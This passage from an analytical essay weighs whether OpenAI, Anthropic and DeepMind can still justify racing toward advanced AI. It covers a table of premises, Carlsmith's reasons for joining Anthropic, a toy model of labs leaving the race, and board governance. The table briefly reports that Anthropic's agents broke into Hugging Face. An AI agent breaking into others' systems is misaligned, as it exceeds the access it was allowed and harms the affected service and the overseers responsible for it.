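| AI would come anyway | Holds: OpenAI and Anthropic both had higher scores in June | Holds: Anthropic nearly matched its best score in seven weeks | Holds: OpenAI was already slightly ahead in June |
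| It adds little speed | Probably holds for model releases; unknown for research that others build on | Doubtful: Anthropic moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's | Doubtful: OpenAI put more into coding after an update to Claude Code |
| It is safer than its replacement | Unknown | Unknown: its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it then paused some training | Plausible but unverified: it kept Mythos off general sale for four months |
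| Rivals copy it | Unknown | Too early: Amodei has welcomed its perplexity measure | Partly holds: rivals published similar safety frameworks, and OpenAI matched its promise on evaluators |
| It would stop when it should | Unknown: Google would have to agree | Partly tested, after incidents | Partly tested: it delayed a model by six weeks, but it withdrew its promise to pause alone |

The claim that AI would come anyway is the only one that clearly holds for all three labs, because each can point to the other two. DeepMind's column has the most unknowns, which makes the other two labs harder to assess as well. If Anthropic closed, Google would replace much of it, so nobody can say how much safer Anthropic is than its replacement without knowing how careful Google is.

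The founders' original arguments have held up less well than the general premises. The best argument for DeepMind depended on a long lead, but OpenAI was ahead of it by the end of 2023. Altman argued in 2015 that OpenAI was needed so that someone other than Google would build AI first. That argument no longer justifies OpenAI, because if OpenAI closed tomorrow, the likely leader would be Anthropic. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI and is a separate company from Google, although Google owns part of it.

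Anthropic's argument that safety research needs frontier models has weakened as open-weight models have improved, but it has not quite expired. Researchers could run an unusually clean test of it by repeating Anthropic's important safety findings on open-weight models and seeing how many they would have reached without access to Claude.

### Carlsmith's comparison

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's whole future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He also thinks no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of, which he spent much of a year writing up, amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem.

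He still judged Anthropic to be good for the world on balance, though with less confidence than he would like. He reasons that a frontier lab can do some useful things better than others can, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can study alarming behavior in the newest models and publish what it finds, set an example for the industry, support regulation, and warn governments with some authority. He thinks these benefits outweigh its part in speeding up the race, and he feels worse about the current field when he imagines it without Anthropic.

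That is the existence counterfactual, and Carlsmith gives two warnings about it in his footnotes. The first is that imagining a world without Anthropic means imagining what its staff would be doing instead. The second is that one argument against Anthropic is that it has drawn too much of the AI safety community's talent into one place, where people may come to think alike and hesitate to criticize their employer. If those people had spread out across governments, universities and other labs, the world without Anthropic might be better than it looks when we only remove the company from the present one. In the model, this is the question of how large C is.

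Imagining that nobody else would have done what Anthropic did can also easily bias the comparison in its favor. A world with only OpenAI and Google at the frontier might have had less cooperation with government testers and much less money for safety research. But Anthropic's founders and staff would exist in that world too, and many would still be worried about AI safety.

Carlsmith doesn't think his decision to join Anthropic depends on whether the company does more good than harm. Somebody who joins a harmful organisation should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is doing, but a safety researcher inside it may push in a better direction. He thinks people he knows at more harmful institutions are right to work there. This is a sound view about careers, but it means that the presence of thoughtful people at a lab is weak evidence that the lab's justification still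 holds. Carlsmith says he wrote his explanation partly to stop people from reading his move as a fuller endorsement than it was.

Greg Colbourn, a commenter on Carlsmith's post, thought it read like a full justification for not taking the job. His best point was that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of working as a lobbyist or diplomat for a treaty that would restrain Anthropic and everyone else. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith weighed the same arguments differently. But Carlsmith had considered efforts to restrain the whole field, and he supports them. He didn't want to rely only on them, because somebody still has to do the safety research that a pause would allow time for.

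He also wrote that a time may come when Anthropic should "basically just unilaterally drop out of the race" and turn to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. He wished he were more confident that the company would do it. Michael Dickens, another commenter, asked what conditions would make dropping out a good idea. Carlsmith's post names none, and the question is still open.

His own reasons suggest what could count against staying. He values Anthropic for what it can do at the frontier, so one sign would be a year in which it published no important finding about dangerous behavior that outsiders could not have made. Another would be keeping such a finding secret for commercial reasons. He thinks Anthropic should support a good global agreement to hold back superintelligence, so lobbying against one would be a clear sign. And if its next model could do something dangerous that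 no rival was close to matching, the claim that others would build it anyway would not hold for that model.

### Why expiry does not settle what to do next

A negative value in the table doesn't by itself show that a lab should close, because the formula assumes that its people, chips and customers would then leave the race, and they might go to its rivals instead. Inflection's researchers, for example, kept building AI after their company stopped competing. Customers would presumably move to another lab within days, and their payments would help fund its next model.

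By the simple test, staying is worth −0.4 for the lab with four rivals and B = 6. Suppose that if the lab closed, half of its effort would pass to the rivals and the other half would leave the race. Closing would then delay the capability by less, so the harm avoided falls from 0.6 to 0.27. It would also free only half the fixed cost for better uses. Staying is then worth 1.2 − 0.27 − 0.5, or 0.43. With these numbers, the lab should stay once about a quarter of its effort would otherwise go to its rivals, even though its justification has expired by the simple test.

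How a lab leaves therefore matters a great deal. A sale to a competitor gives the buyer nearly everything the lab has. In Carlsmith's version, the company keeps its staff and turns to advocacy and public safety research, so competitors gain much less, as long as the staff agree and somebody pays them. A lab can also stay in business and give up the lead, and by Amodei's account it would then lose only part of its influence.

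Staying does harm that the formula leaves out, because every lab that stays adds to the other labs' evidence that AI would come anyway. Carlsmith considers a version of this objection, in which the race looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab gains by competing, although all would do better by cooperating, so perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it would like everyone to follow, and stop. He rejects this because some labs, and some people who might start one, seem determined to go ahead whatever anybody else does. Their choices don't depend on Anthropic's reasoning, so Anthropic can't influence them by following a good policy itself.

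The toy model supports him up to a point. Suppose that there are ten equal labs, each with a rate of 0.1 a year. Five are careful, and the other five would go ahead regardless. Let q again be the value of a careful lab's extra care, in years of preparation. If one careful lab leaves, the capability arrives 0.11 years later, and the chance that a careful lab comes first falls from 50% to 44.4%. If all five leave, it arrives a year later, and the chance falls to zero. Leaving breaks even at q = 2 in both cases. In general, if g labs would go ahead regardless and each lab has rate λ, careful labs should stay only if

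q > 1/(λg)

The answer is the same whether one of them decides alone or all of them decide together, though acting together raises the stakes ninefold here.

Careful labs can also easily make the mistake of counting one another in g, which should include only the labs that would go ahead regardless. If each of the five careful labs counts the other four as reckless, it takes g to be nine and stays whenever its extra care is worth more than 1.1 years. If that care is worth a year and a half, all five stay, although the world would gain three months of preparation if they all left. The error is worse when fewer labs are reckless. With one reckless lab among ten, the correct threshold rises to ten years, and with none, no amount of extra care justifies going on.

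So a lab that says others would build AI anyway should say which others it means and whether it has asked them. If Anthropic believes what OpenAI's leaders wrote in November about superintelligence, OpenAI may not belong in g. If it doesn't, a proposal that includes inspections would be an easy way to test whether they meant it. Carlsmith relied on what some developers say, which is reasonable evidence, but people who expect a race have a motive to sound determined.

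### Who should judge

Amodei's promise to stop leaves the judgment to Anthropic. Its leaders know the most about its models, but they have the most to lose, in money and in reputation. Carlsmith saw this problem in his own case, so he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. He acknowledged that some risk of distortion would remain. A company with investors can't easily do the same. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

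A board is the usual answer, but its members need some distance from the business. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, points out that nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the business it controls. The other two can ask awkward questions but can't outvote them. One of the two is Paul Christiano, the safety researcher whose work influenced Anthropic's 2023 policy. OpenAI appointed him in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in its agreement with California.

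Formal power may not be enough either. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, saying it had lost confidence in his candor, pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought him back within five days, and the board was replaced. Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) concludes that the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI true to its charter lost. A board that tried to close the company, rather than dismiss its chief executive, would presumably face much more resistance.

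Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger arrangement on paper because its members own no shares. Michaël Trazzi, commenting on Carlsmith's post, asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to leave the race. His understanding was that by November 2024 the trust controlled three of the five board seats, so investors could not dismiss Amodei by themselves. But a large enough majority of voting shareholders might be able to change the trust first and then the board. Another commenter suggested tracking who holds the votes, because an early investor such as Jaan Tallinn would surely oppose such a change. The stock-market listing a year later brought in many new shareholders, which makes tracking the votes more useful.

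Courts have not yet ruled on the question, since Musk's case against OpenAI failed on timing alone. The regulators Amodei wants could block a dangerous model, but they would judge models one at a time, so a lab could pass every test and still speed up the race. Embedded evaluators have the same limitation, and thezvi doubts that audits and self-written risk reports will constrain labs. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California law and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own decisions.

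A sensible arrangement would have outsiders establish the facts and people without shares in the lab decide whether its justification still holds, using conditions the lab had published beforehand. The burden of proof also matters, because so much of the table above consists of unknowns. If critics have to prove that a justification has expired, every unknown counts in the lab's favor, and the lab can keep going indefinitely by disclosing little. Requiring the lab to show each year that its justification still holds would make those unknowns count against it. This is fairer because the lab controls most of the evidence, and it would give Google in particular a reason to publish more.

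### One justification after another

Even a well-chosen judge can't declare a justification expired if the lab keeps changing it. OpenAI's case in 2015 was that it needed to beat Google. By 2018 it was preventing a late race, and in the principles of April 2026 it was spreading the benefits and power of AI widely. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* (2026) observes that the principle of universal prosperity also supports OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power, and that OpenAI reserves the right to change course under the principle of adaptability. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* (2026) reports that Altman did promise to be more open about when, how and why the principles change. That would help if OpenAI also explained what happened to the reasons it no longer gives.

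Amodei maintains that Anthropic's theory has stayed the same, and he is partly right. He still argues for building carefully and getting rivals to raise their standards, as the company did in 2023. But Anthropic's restraint about pushing the frontier has given way. Carlsmith thinks the restraint was genuine, because Anthropic gave something up for it, and that benefiting from a sincere intention that later changes is different from breaking a promise. That is a fair defense of the founders' honesty, but people who joined or funded the company because of the restraint can reasonably want a new argument for a lab that leads.

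In September Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. These are reasons for somebody in a democracy to build AI, but not much of a reason for Anthropic in particular. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would supply the same benefits some weeks later and keep most of the American lead over China. The reasons that apply only to Anthropic are that it is more careful than OpenAI and Google and that it makes them more careful.

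A lab's new reasons for existing aren't always excuses. The world changed between 2015 and 2026, and a lab that kept repeating its first argument regardless would be foolish. The danger is that a lab becomes easier to justify once it exists. A founder needs several premises to be true at once. Suppose the premises are that AI is coming anyway, that the lab will add little speed, and that it will be safer than the lab that would otherwise take its place. If each has an independent 90% chance of being true, all three hold only 73% of the time. Once the lab exists, its defenders tend to need only one good reason out of many. If they have five independent reasons, each with an even chance of failing, all five fail only 3% of the time, so the lab will almost always have a justification left.

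A lab could guard against this by saying publicly when an old reason no longer holds and what would make each new one expire. It could also ask whether the new reason would have persuaded its founders to start the company with the same money and people and today's rivals. Among these three labs, the closest thing to a published expiry condition is still the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with another project and start assisting it.
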